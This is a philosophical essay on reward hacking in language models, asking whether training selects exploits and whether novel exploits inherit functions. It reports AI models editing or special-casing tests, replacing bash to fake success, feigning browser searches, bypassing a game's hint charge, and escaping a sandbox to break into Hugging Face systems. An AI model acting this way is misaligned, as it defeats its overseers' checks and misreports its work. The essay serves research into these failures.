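A coding run at OpenAI is strong evidence that reward can select an exploit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the run in an appendix. OpenAI trained a model from its o3-mini family on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model had changed the unit tests. By the end of training, the model was hacking about 80% of the time. This was reward tampering, because the edited tests determined the score.

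A second copy of the model, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, attempted to hack close to 0% of the time at the same point in training. This is a better comparison than the first model's starting rate, because a rise from that rate could also be due to other changes during training. The two copies differed in whether the grader rewarded edited tests, so that reward very probably explains the difference in hacking.

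The run also seems to have influenced a behavior it did not select for. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI gave both models questions that they could answer only with tools they did not have. As training went on, the hacking model became more likely to state an answer confidently anyway, while the strictly graded model became less likely to. The training tasks were programming problems, so no reward had depended on bluffing about missing tools. But the hacking model was no more likely than the other to invent facts about events after its training data ended, and neither model showed any malice on the main set of test questions.

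### Exploits the models had read about

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), the researchers arranged for the model to make its first attempt at an exploit. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes two versions of the method. In one, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each task) told the model about some hacks. In the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, that described the hacks. The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the hacks worked.

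The three hacks were returning an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with, ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, and altering the testing software so that every result read "passed". Models that learned to hack went on to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research.

According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts. This matters because, under the update formula, an exploit with a negligible probability never gets the large push from its own reward, and the small pushes from other actions need not make it more likely.

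Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models: two sizes of Olmo and two of GPT-OSS. They wrote about 70,000 synthetic documents that taught the models about the hacks but largely did not make them more inclined to hack before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. The hacks would have earned the same reward in each case, but a reward can reinforce a hack only if the model receives it. When the prompt also described the hacks, all four models learned them.

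In the prompt-only version, the instructions described the hacks and told the models not to use them. The models still learned to hack with most of the settings tried, which is good evidence that reward, not obedience to the prompt, made hacking common. One Olmo model learned to hack and later stopped, so a reinforced exploit can also fade before training ends. For comparison, Golechha and colleagues trained models the same way with the hacks disabled.

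Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents or hints. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, in a varied set of exploitable coding environments, starting with easier ones to encourage exploration. Both models found hacks on their own. Some of the tests were hard to overwrite or special-case, and GPT-OSS got around them by replacing *bash*, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success. Yudelson and Ivanov had expected that getting around these tests would take real reasoning.

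In the SWE-Fixer environment, GPT-OSS learned to change the test configuration so that all tests were skipped. Kimi never found a hack there, so that environment reinforced none in Kimi. Identifying which exploits training had reinforced in a given model would therefore require records of what the model tried, because a list of the flaws in a company's training environments would not reveal them.

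On Garson's or Shea's account, an exploit gets its function from the reinforcement that follows its first appearance. It makes no difference whether the model first hard-coded because it had read about the trick, because a prompt mentioned it, or by chance.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 brought a new misbehaviour called "calculator hacking" to ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) defines it as the model using the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it a form of reward hacking and reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of the misaligned behaviours tracked across several releases.

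The behaviour persisted after that model. Williams and colleagues measured it in real conversations at 11.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 (about one turn in 2,800) for GPT-5.4.

Neither account identifies the reward that produced the habit. A bug that rewarded any use of the browser would explain it well. Typing a sum into the browser would then earn as much reward as a real search, so training would make the habit more common. If that explanation is right, calculator hacking is a reinforced exploit. Unlike the laboratory cases, it persists in deployment where it usually gains nothing, since no checker counts browser calls when a ChatGPT user asks an ordinary question. The model repeats it because its trained weights still make it likely.

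The figures for successive models are harder to interpret. A model's weights are fixed during deployment, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each had further training, which might have rewarded the habit again or just failed to remove it. Differences in what users asked could also account for part of the rise, since the rates of many misbehaviours varied from week to week even for a single model.

OpenAI also tried to predict the rate for GPT-5.4 by having the model answer conversations from an earlier deployment. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The probability a policy gives an action depends on the situation, and evidently a difference that looks trivial to an engineer can change that probability a great deal.

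### What a patched environment can establish

Outsiders usually see only that a behaviour is common, or that it became more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models exploit specifications more often after reinforcement learning than before it. Such a comparison can't show whether training rewarded the exploits or made the models better at reasoning, and so better at finding exploits that it never rewarded.

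Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built an environment that can distinguish between these explanations. It contains 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program fails them. The model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or, like the coding agent, by hard-coding the expected outputs. The researchers trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 24 steps and described the hacks in its prompt. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was hacking almost every time by the end.

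They also trained the model on the same problems, with the same training method, in a patched version where the hacks do not work. If hacking becomes common only in the version where it raises the score, its effect on the score explains why it became common, as premise (1) requires. OpenAI's stricter grader provides the same kind of evidence.

A patched control works best if honest attempts can still earn a reward. Otherwise every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, and the weights do not change. A control whose weights never change would still rule out the prompt alone as the cause of the hacking, but it would not show whether a model learning to program well would have started to hack anyway. OpenAI's run is stronger on this point because its tasks were ordinary programming problems.

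Zero advantages also limit how long selection lasts. Jose and Stastny used a method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Once every attempt in the group hacks and passes, none is better than average and the model stops updating. They conclude that each run gets roughly one transition's worth of updates towards hacking, whether the change comes early or late. After that, reward no longer makes hacking more common, but it still protects hacking, because an honest solution would fail the wrong tests and the negative advantage would push the model back towards hacking. Natural selection does something similar when it removes harmful mutations from a trait that every member of a species already has.

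The experiment also separates an exploit from its side effects. Models that learned to hack became more willing to do other harmful things, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. In some runs, the training prompt included a line saying that hacking was acceptable in this case. Those models also learned to hack, but they scored about as low on the tests of other harmful behaviour as models that had never learned to hack. Reward selected the same exploits with and without that line, so on Garson's account hacking has the same function in both sets of models. The side effects depended on something else, perhaps what the network already associated with cheating.

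### Drugs and buggy rewards

In all these cases, the training procedure correctly strengthened what earned reward, but the wrong behaviour earned it. Philosophers have argued over a biological counterpart. When an animal does something that turns out better than expected, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the action. Dopamine here works much like the advantage in the update formula. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines also trigger its release, but without the good outcome that normally causes it, so the brain strengthens whatever behaviour led to the drug.

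Garson and Papineau discussed this case in 2019 as a problem for Millikan's theory, and Roloff defends the theory against them. Both sides agree that drug-seeking behaviour has a function but disagree about what kind.

Garson and Papineau argue that drug-seeking has a *persistence function*, which a thing gets by outlasting others because of its effects. Drug-seeking outlasted other behaviour because it led to the drug, so leading the person to the drug is its function. They deny that Millikan's theory can supply a function here. It would have to be a derived proper function, which a new item gets from the selected mechanism that produced it. But in their view, drug-seeking does not come from the normal operation of that mechanism, because the drug has short-circuited it.

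Roloff replies that Millikan never required normal operation. An item can have a derived function even if the way it came about only "approximates (in some undefined degree)" the way the mechanism worked in its past successes. Millikan needs this latitude because, on her theory, a false belief is still a belief, although the process that formed it did not go as it does when it forms a true one. In the drug case most of the process is normal, since dopamine strengthens connections as it always has and only its source is unusual. Roloff adds that nothing need be broken, just as a coffee machine with no coffee in it need not be broken.

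Roloff does not say exactly what the derived function of drug-seeking is, but the definition suggests that it is to get something good for the animal. An item's derived function must be something that its producer has the function of doing by making the item. The brain's learning mechanism helps the animal get things that are good for it by strengthening behaviour. On this reading, drug-seeking fails to perform its derived function, though it performs its persistence function, which is to get the drug, very well.

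Suppose that a bug in the company's training code gives a reward of 1 to any postage program that prints "passed". The agent discovers this by chance, and soon most of its programs print "passed" and compute nothing. Garson and Papineau's view implies that the habit has the function of earning the reward, which it always does. On Roloff's view, the habit can also inherit a function from the training procedure. If the procedure's function is to produce agents that write working code, then printing "passed" has the function of helping to produce working code, and it always fails to do so. The update rule worked correctly, because it raised the right logit by the right amount for the reward it received.

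Hard-coding is more like eating an artificial sweetener than taking a drug. The sweetener tastes of sugar and so sets off the usual response to food. Similarly, with hard-coding, the tests run normally, the program passes them, and the reward follows by the usual route. Nothing has short-circuited the process, so Garson and Papineau's objection to derived functions has less force here. Editing the tests, as OpenAI's model did, is more like taking a drug.

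A bug must also favour some attempts over others to select anything. If it gave every attempt a reward of 1, all advantages would be zero. If it gave rewards at random, the agent's habits would drift, and some would become common by luck. Those habits would have no persistence function, because nothing they did explains why they became common. It is unclear whether they would have a function on Roloff's view, which doesn't specify how closely a process must resemble its past successes.

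Both verdicts on the bug depend on what training procedures are for. The answer is fairly clear for the brain, because evolution had many generations to tie dopamine to food and other benefits. It is less clear for language models, because reinforcement learning for them is recent. If companies kept their training methods because the resulting models did useful work, those methods are for producing useful work, and an exploit fails at its derived function. But companies also choose methods by their benchmark scores. If a method stayed in use because of high scores, its function may be to produce them. An exploit that raises the score would then perform its derived function too, and the two views would agree about it.

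A behaviour could have both kinds of function, so hard-coding could have one that it performs and another that it fails to perform. Roloff accepts that a behaviour could have both, but has doubts about whether the brain's connections form the kind of population that Garson's theory needs.

The choice between them matters more for a new exploit. Stalling never went through the selection that a persistence function requires, but the trained agent may be the kind of mechanism that can give it a derived function.

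## Exploits that a model first finds after training

Stalling never earned the coding agent a reward, so something other than past reward must lead the agent to it. The agent's weights are fixed, so only its context can change, as it opens files and gets results back. It has no reason to stall with an empty loop until it reads the checker's code, which leaves unfinished runs out of the percentage.

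### Getting round the price of a hint

Gerson and Aditya observed something similar in two games. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro play chess and a six-by-six version of tic-tac-toe against a computer. In the tic-tac-toe game, four in a row wins. A win adds 10 points to the model's score, and a draw or a loss subtracts 1. The opponent plays perfectly and moves first, which is enough to win on this board. A model can ask the game program for the best next move, but each hint lowers its score. Gerson and Aditya prompted the models to get the highest score they could and to learn the game by reading the program.

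In one run, GPT-5 considered whether to buy a hint. According to a summary of its reasoning, it worked out that the charge applied only to the hint *command*, and that the engine behind it was ordinary Python code that it could load directly. It noted that this "feels ethically questionable", then planned a script to load the engine and get the moves for free, which would be specification gaming. In another run, it saw that the program read the winner from a board file and considered writing four Os in a row into that file, which would be reward tampering.

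The rules impose a charge for getting hints, but the program imposes it for using a command. GPT-5 found this gap by reading the program, and general knowledge of how Python programs fit together was enough to exploit it. OpenAI releases only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning, which may omit or distort parts of it, so the model's actions are stronger evidence. Gerson and Aditya took one game in which GPT-5 had read the program and lost a practice round, then ran the rest of the game 200 times from that point. GPT-5 exploited the game in 43 of them. Every run started with the same weights and history, so the differences came from randomness in how the model samples its words.

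Some exploits are much rarer. In a separate run, GPT-5 loaded the hint engine directly. Gerson and Aditya reran the model 20 times from the point just before this, and it never did so again. Because the weights were frozen, a lucky find like this could not become more common, as it might have in training.

Training can make an exploit more common without ever rewarding it. Suppose the coding agent reads the checker in 90% of packing jobs, spots the gap in half of those, and stalls in a fifth of the cases where it spots the gap. It then stalls in 9% of jobs (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2). If more training on honest programming makes it better at reading code, so that it spots the gap in 80% of the jobs where it reads the checker, stalling rises to 14.4%. Reading the surrounding code, planning several commands ahead and carrying on after a setback all help with honest work, so training would strengthen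 them even though it never rewarded stalling.

### When the honest move costs more

Gerson and Aditya also varied the point penalty for taking a hint, ran each model 20 times at each penalty, and recorded whether it first took a hint or tried to cheat. As the penalty rose, all three models shifted steadily from hints to cheating. At a penalty of 11 points, a player who wins with one hint finishes on −1, the same as a loser, and the three models almost never took one. Three weaker models (o3-mini and two sizes of GPT-OSS) often took one at that penalty. In both games, Gemini 3 Pro cheated most readily and GPT-5 least readily.

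If the models had a fixed habit of exploiting any flaw they saw, their cheating would not have varied with the number of points charged for a hint. The researchers set that number, and the models had to work out from the prompt what a hint was worth. So the choice to exploit seems to depend on weighing gains and losses within the session, which would help to explain how a model can arrive at an exploit it has never tried. But the models were not simply maximising points, since they sometimes bought hints even though cheating would have lost them no points. Gerson and Aditya suggest that a bias against cheating may explain this.

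Earlier events in a session also affected how often the models cheated. GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. When the researchers told the models how a practice game had gone instead of having them play it, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. The o3 model also became more likely to cheat after it tried to read the opponent's code and got only an error message with no useful information about the game. The attempt may have had this effect because it left o3's own talk of maximising its score in the model's context, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

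### What would show that an exploit is new

The games don't show that these exploits were new to the models. Outsiders seldom see training records, so they usually have to infer that an exploit was never reinforced, and some grounds for inferring this are much better than others.

A search of the training records would give the most direct evidence of whether a model first found an exploit after training. Anthropic ran such a search after several Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It was looking for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that gets in the way of its task, such as signs that its surroundings are real. Biased reasoning is not an exploit, but the same method would work for one. The search showed that biased reasoning had occurred during training, with classifiers flagging mild forms in roughly 2% to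 4% of the reinforcement learning episodes they read. A narrower pattern, in which Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated, appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes.

A search of training records can find no cases of an exploit even if some occurred. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 episodes at random from a run of ten million and finds no stalling. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (the 95% upper bound), or 300 cases in the whole run. If the classifier used in the search misses half of the cases in the sample, that bound rises to 600. A search can also miss cases because it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins missed one of the four incidents the company eventually found, because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

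Developers do not know all the flaws in their own environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a freeze of about a month, during which the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. Other flaws had gone undetected.

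The records must also come from the training that produced the model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The released model doesn't include the updates from those three days, so a reward given then would not have reinforced an exploit in that model. The opposite mistake is possible when a developer trains a new model on an older model's outputs, because the new model can pick up a habit that only the older model's training rewarded, as may have happened with OpenAI's goblins.

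Comparing checkpoints from before, during and after reinforcement learning provides a second kind of evidence. If an exploit is no more common at the end than at the start, reward probably did not select it. Anthropic found that mild biased reasoning stayed level or fell during training, and concluded that its training environments did not directly encourage this reasoning, though it never found a definitive cause. But a rate could also stay level because rewards in some tasks offset penalties in others. A rising rate doesn't prove that the exploit earned reward, since training on other behavior could raise it through shared weights, or the model could have become better at reading code.

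Finally, an exploit may depend on something that did not exist during training, such as a bug that a later version of some software introduced. The type of exploit is new only if the new thing is part of how it works. If the firm wrote the warehouse checker after the agent's release, training never rewarded stalling on *this* checker, but it could have rewarded the same trick on an older checker with the same flaw.

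### Reading about an exploit

A model may know about an exploit from its training text. Gerson and Aditya adapted their chess game from a demonstration by Palisade Research, in which a model hacked its environment to beat a chess engine. If a later model's training text included accounts of that demonstration, the later model would already know that another model had done this.

Learning to predict an account of cheating at chess is different from being rewarded for cheating. In pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict existing text, each update depends on how well the model predicted the next word, not on the score that cheating brings. The model would have received the same updates if the trick had never worked, as long as the text describing it was the same. Training here selects a disposition to write what the account says.

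Text can still change what a model does. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it. In these preliminary experiments, the documents could either increase or decrease how often the models hacked. Like shared weights, such documents can influence behavior without selection.

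One could object that the text would *not* have been the same if the trick had failed, because people tend to write about tricks that work. An exploit's success when people used it may then help to explain why a model learned it. On a theory like Millikan's, in which copying matters, the model might count as continuing a line of human cheats. Premise (1) allows for retention of any kind, so this objection has some force for famous exploits. It has little force for stalling if the agent worked out how to stall from a checker that nobody had written about.

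By these standards, the games provide only suggestive evidence of novelty. Gerson and Aditya devised the priced hint for their experiment, so training probably didn't reward any of the models for avoiding that particular charge. But loading a module directly and editing a file that records the result are general tricks that some training tasks could plausibly have rewarded. The researchers could use the models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not search training records or compare checkpoints.

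### Tests that no correct program can pass

Unlike the games, where a model could buy a hint, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) left no honest way to score. The researchers took 103 programming problems and 349 software repair tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, respectively, and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects the wrong value, such as 5 where the correct answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests demand both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that the known correct repair failed the altered tests.

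The prompt told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. A model could pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate is also the rate at which it exploited the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

These rates depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model had another way to finish. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, changing the instructions from loose to strict cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models end the session by flagging the task for a human. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the exploiting by the two OpenAI models therefore seems to have come from persisting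 when they had no other accepted way to finish.

The researchers sorted the exploits into four types. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value needed to pass it, as the coding agent did on the postage task. GPT-5 built an object that counted as equal to any string, so it would match both strings when a test compared it with two different ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a function that counted its own calls so that it could return different answers on the first and second calls.

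The altered tests were new, but training has rewarded three of the four types of exploit in at least one model: editing tests at OpenAI, returning expected values in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and using an object that equals everything in Anthropic's experiment with production coding environments. These cases don't prove that training rewarded the same exploit in every model that used it on ImpossibleBench, but they are a reason not to assume by default that an exploit was new to the model.

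The call counter is a better candidate. Ordinary tests rarely require two different answers to the same question, so ordinary training tasks would rarely reward a program for giving them. Broken tasks might, though, and Anthropic's freeze shows that a developer's training mix can contain many of them. Without a search of the training records, we can say only that the call counter may be novel and that the other three types are probably familiar to at least some models.

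### The evaluation of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models got out of that environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A main cause was that they were trying to cheat by finding the benchmark's solutions. An internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of this.

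Persistence seems to have mattered here too. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. The models rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join in.

Most of the models involved had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores and was, strictly speaking, a failed attempt at an exploit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded from their own analysis of transcripts that the break-in was mostly an attempt to learn how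 the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The break-in relied on security flaws that OpenAI had not known about, but the internal model may already have been familiar with them. It was trained during a period when models could already reach the internet without permission. The break-in may therefore not be an example of a new exploit.

When OpenAI searched its training records, it also found related behaviour that had earned reward. Its technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to change the time shown on a social media post but had no proper tool. It gave itself powers over its computer that the task had not granted, changed the time and also earned a reward.

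Such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI says that training reinforced this behaviour and that this may have contributed to the July behaviour. The increase alone would not prove that training reinforced the probing, for the reasons given above, but together with the known cases in which probing was rewarded, it is fairly strong evidence. The July behaviour was not novel if the type is "going outside the permitted environment to get an answer". The two rewarded examples do not fall under the narrower type "breaking into another company's systems", because both took place within OpenAI's own systems.

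OpenAI reached this result only after it had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour, so a search before July might have found much less. Outsiders could not check the finding. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days working on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but earlier incidents from training were outside the scope of their investigation.

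Anthropic has since run a controlled comparison of its own models in a simplified simulation of the July incident. None of the production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed environments did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had earlier found a similar contrast in an Opus-class model before and after training on 80 environments that it knew or suspected were exploitable. Unlike in the games or on ImpossibleBench, Anthropic knows which environments the model was trained on and could search the records. If none of those environments rewarded a break-in, then rewards for other exploits led the model to this new one.

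## Whether a new exploit inherits a function from a more general disposition

If rewards for some exploits can lead a model to others, a new exploit has a link to past selection. Training never rewarded the coding agent for stalling, but it shaped the network that produced the stalling program. Premise (1) omits this link because it covers only earlier items of the same type. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a new item can also inherit a function from the mechanism that made it.

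### The chameleon and the bee

A chameleon's skin contains cells that rearrange its pigment. If selection favoured these cells for camouflage, their function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than to produce any particular colour. Millikan calls this a *relational* proper function, because the cells are supposed to produce something that bears a given relation to something else. If the chameleon climbs onto a branch with green and brown blotches, the cells' function there is to produce green and brown blotches. Millikan calls this an *adapted* proper function, and it follows from the relational function and the actual background.

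The blotched pattern has a function too, even if no chameleon has ever displayed it before. Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* that the pattern cannot have a direct proper function, because it is not a copy of earlier patterns. But the cells match the background to hide the chameleon from predators, and the pattern inherits this function as its *derived* proper function.

Millikan's other standard example is the honey bee. A bee that has found nectar goes back to the hive and performs a "waggle dance", and the direction and length of the dance depend on where the nectar is. Roloff lists three functions of the mechanism that produces the dance: producing a dance that bears a certain relation to the nectar's position, making other bees fly there, and bringing in nectar. If today's nectar lies to the southeast, today's dance is for making bees fly southeast, even if no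 bee has danced for that spot before.

Roloff sets out Millikan's definition as three conditions. A new item has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if

(D1) its producer has both F1 and F2 as proper functions,

(D2) the producer performs F2 by first performing F1, and

(D3) the producer made the item in a way that approximates a Normal explanation of how it performs F1.

For the bee, F1 is producing the dance and F2 is sending other bees to the nectar. D2 excludes pairs of functions in which neither is a step towards the other. For example, a duck's feathers keep it warm and keep it afloat, but it does not float by being warm. A "Normal" explanation, in Millikan's sense, describes how things of that kind did their job when they succeeded in the past.

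How new an item can be and still have a derived function depends on how wide its producer's relational function is. A bee's dance can be for a new place but not for a new kind of thing. Roloff thinks people's concept-forming mechanisms have a far wider function, which is to form a concept of whatever the person has just come across. When someone first hears about democracy, their concept of it has the derived function of collecting information about democracies, although no human ancestor gained anything from having that concept.

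### Is the device ad hoc?

In a passage from his 2019 book that Roloff quotes, Justin Garson complains that Millikan first denies direct functions to things that do not reproduce, then uses a second kind, derived functions, to give them functions after all. He admits that derived functions would "do that job", but thinks she should not need them. His own theory, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), gives a function directly to a behaviour that becomes more frequent because it brings food, so it does not need derived functions to cover such behaviours.

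Roloff replies that derived functions are not a second kind of function. Cameras, blood pressure gauges and chameleons' skin cells plainly have relational functions on any theory. If the cells are for hiding the chameleon by matching its background, then "this green pattern is for hiding the chameleon" only redescribes what the cells are for in a particular place. The same history of selection supports both statements. Roloff gives a similar answer to another critic, Capraru, who objects that direct functions come from selection and derived ones from what a mechanism is doing now.

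Roloff adds that Garson's theory has derived functions too. Suppose a rat learns to press whichever lever is lit. On Garson's theory, the habit has a function because it brought food, and the function is relational because the right lever depends on the light. If an experimenter installs a new lever and lights it, the rat's first press of that lever is surely for getting food. It would be odd to say this press has no function until it has been rewarded a few times.

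This reply seems right, and it damages the argument about stalling. The contrast between hard-coding and stalling looked sharpest on Garson's theory, but moving from Millikan's theory to Garson's does not avoid the objection if persistence functions can be relational. Premise (1) is too strict on both theories. A thing can also have the function of producing an effect if it came from a mechanism that selection favoured for producing that effect. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that stalling did not come from such a mechanism.

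If a product's derived function only redescribes what its producer is for, stalling cannot inherit a function that its producer lacks. We need to know what training selected in the agent before we can know what functions its products inherit.

### A new dance for a new checker

The objection assumes that training strengthened a mechanism in the agent that fits programs to checks. Given a task and whatever the agent can see of the check, this mechanism leads the agent to write a program that will pass.

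| | Honey bee | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | The mechanism that produces dances | Whatever in the network fits programs to checks |
| F1 | Produce a dance that corresponds to the nectar's position | Write a program that suits the check |
| F2 | Send other bees to the nectar | Get a high score |
| Circumstance | Nectar to the southeast | A checker that ignores unfinished runs |
| New item | A dance for a new spot | A program that stalls on the harder orders |

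On this view, each hard-coded postage program is like an earlier dance, and stalling is like a new one. Stalling's derived function is therefore to get a high score, and it performs that function perfectly.

A modest version of the inheritance claim is hard to deny. When the released agent hard-codes the values a customer's tests expect, those values may never have appeared in training. But the habit of hard-coding is relational, because it is a habit of writing in whatever values the visible tests expect. A table of new values therefore inherits the habit's function, just as a new skin pattern inherits the function of the pigment cells. The same argument does not give stalling a function, because stalling copies nothing.

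D2 is easy to satisfy, because the agent gets its score by first writing a program. But under D2, stalling cannot inherit a function from hard-coding, because the two are alternative ways to get a score and hard-coding did not produce the stalling program. Stalling can inherit a function only from something that produces both behaviors.

D1 requires such a producer to exist and training to have selected it for getting high scores. Training favoured both honest coding and hard-coding because they passed tests, but two traits can share an effect without sharing a mechanism. A gazelle's coat makes it hard for lions to see, and its legs make it hard for them to catch. Selection favoured both traits because they kept gazelles alive, but a gazelle has no organ for doing whatever will stop a lion from catching it. If a gazelle happens to stand behind a parked jeep and a lion fails to see it, standing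 there does not inherit a function from the coat or the legs.

The coding agent could be like the gazelle. Training may have given it a habit of solving the task described, a separate habit of copying visible test values, and a general skill at reading code. The agent could use that skill to find the gap in the warehouse checker without having any single mechanism for fitting programs to checks. The skill has its own function, perhaps to find out what a piece of code does. The agent uses it to stall, but also to write nearly everything else.

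### The chameleon on the wrong log

D3 concerns whether the agent produced stalling in roughly the way it produced its past successes. As Kingsbury presents Millikan's account, the closest Normal explanation is the least detailed one that still shows how the thing did its job, under conditions shared by as many past cases as possible. For the postage programs, that explanation might be that the program returned the price each test expected, which covers both the programs that computed the prices and those that copied them.

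Stalling fits this explanation on only 320 of the 500 orders, since the program returned nothing on the other 180. Kingsbury gives an example of a mechanism succeeding by an irregular route. A bright green chameleon is sitting on a brown log, and someone takes pity on it and moves it to green grass. The chameleon is now hidden from predators because its pigment mechanism failed to match the log. A Normal explanation does not have to cover cases like this, and perhaps it does not have to cover stalling either.

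A good reply is that D3 is about how the agent made the program, not how the program got its score. When the agent hard-coded, it read the tests, worked out what they would accept and wrote that. It did the same with the warehouse checker. D3 also asks only for an approximation, which was enough for Roloff to give drug-seeking a derived function. If the brain's learning mechanism comes close enough to its Normal way of working when a drug triggers it, the agent may well do so when it stalls.

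But such a loose reading would include nearly everything. The same network produces every output by reading its context and generating one token after another, so all outputs come about in roughly the same way at that level of description. To determine whether stalling belongs with the agent's other outputs, D3 needs a more specific account of what the agent was doing when it succeeded. Stalling came about in the same way if the agent was looking for whatever the checker would accept, but not if it was copying expected values.

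### Flies, food and small dark things

So the objection depends on how one describes the disposition that training selected, and the postage training fits at least three descriptions.

| Description of what training selected | Which rewarded attempts fit it | What follows for stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task | The honest ones | At most, it inherits a function that it fails to perform |
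| Passing the check | All of them | It inherits a function that it performs |
| Hard-coding the outputs | The hard-coded ones | It inherits nothing, because it is not hard-coding |

Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar problem about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. The brain state that triggers the tongue could be for detecting flies, food, or small dark moving things. As Bergman notes, a stray BB pellet may well trigger it too, though the state does not seem to be about pellets. In Jerry Fodor's version of the problem, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if flies and small dark moving things always coincided where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, and we cannot tell from selection alone which the frog's detector is for.

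A trait can be selected under several descriptions without this being a problem. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen, so they can move to higher ground, where they find richer pasture. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, and we can list them as a chain without contradiction. Returning the expected prices, passing the tests and getting a reward form such a chain, but solving the task and hard-coding do not, because an attempt can do one without the other.

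Millikan's answer for the frog is food. She asks what had to be true for the tongue-darting system to benefit frogs in the way that explains why such systems spread, and movement and darkness did not nourish any frog. A tempting analogy for the agent treats working code as the food and passing tests as the dark speck, which is only a sign of food.

In the history that shaped the agent, passing the tests corresponds to the frog's food, not to the pellets. A frog that ate only pellets would starve, so selection would not preserve a taste for pellets. But training rewarded the agent exactly as much for hard-coding the postage prices as for writing a working program. Garson's theory gives a similar result, since he says that the function of a behaviour learned by trial and error is to produce the reward.

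This supports the view that training selected for passing the check rather than solving the task. It does not show that the agent has one broad mechanism for doing so, and stalling can inherit a function only if such a mechanism exists.

### What would break the tie

Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual system represents a small, dark, moving thing. In her view, selection cannot have favoured the system for responding to nutritional value, because it never did. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, apply the same dispute to learning within one lifetime, which is closer to an AI model's training. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. A connection between neurons that makes the rat eat red things survives because it gets the rat food. On Millikan's approach, the connection's activity represents food, and on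 Neander's it represents red. Garson and Papineau do not choose between them, since on either view learning has created a new function.

To apply Neander's rule to the agent, we look at what the network responded to while it was being rewarded. Suppose it hard-coded prices only when the test file displayed the expected ones, and its behaviour never depended on how the checker counted results. Then training cannot have selected a sensitivity to counting mistakes, and stalling depends on such a mistake. If the agent regularly read the grading code during training and adjusted its programs to it, a broader description of what training selected becomes plausible.

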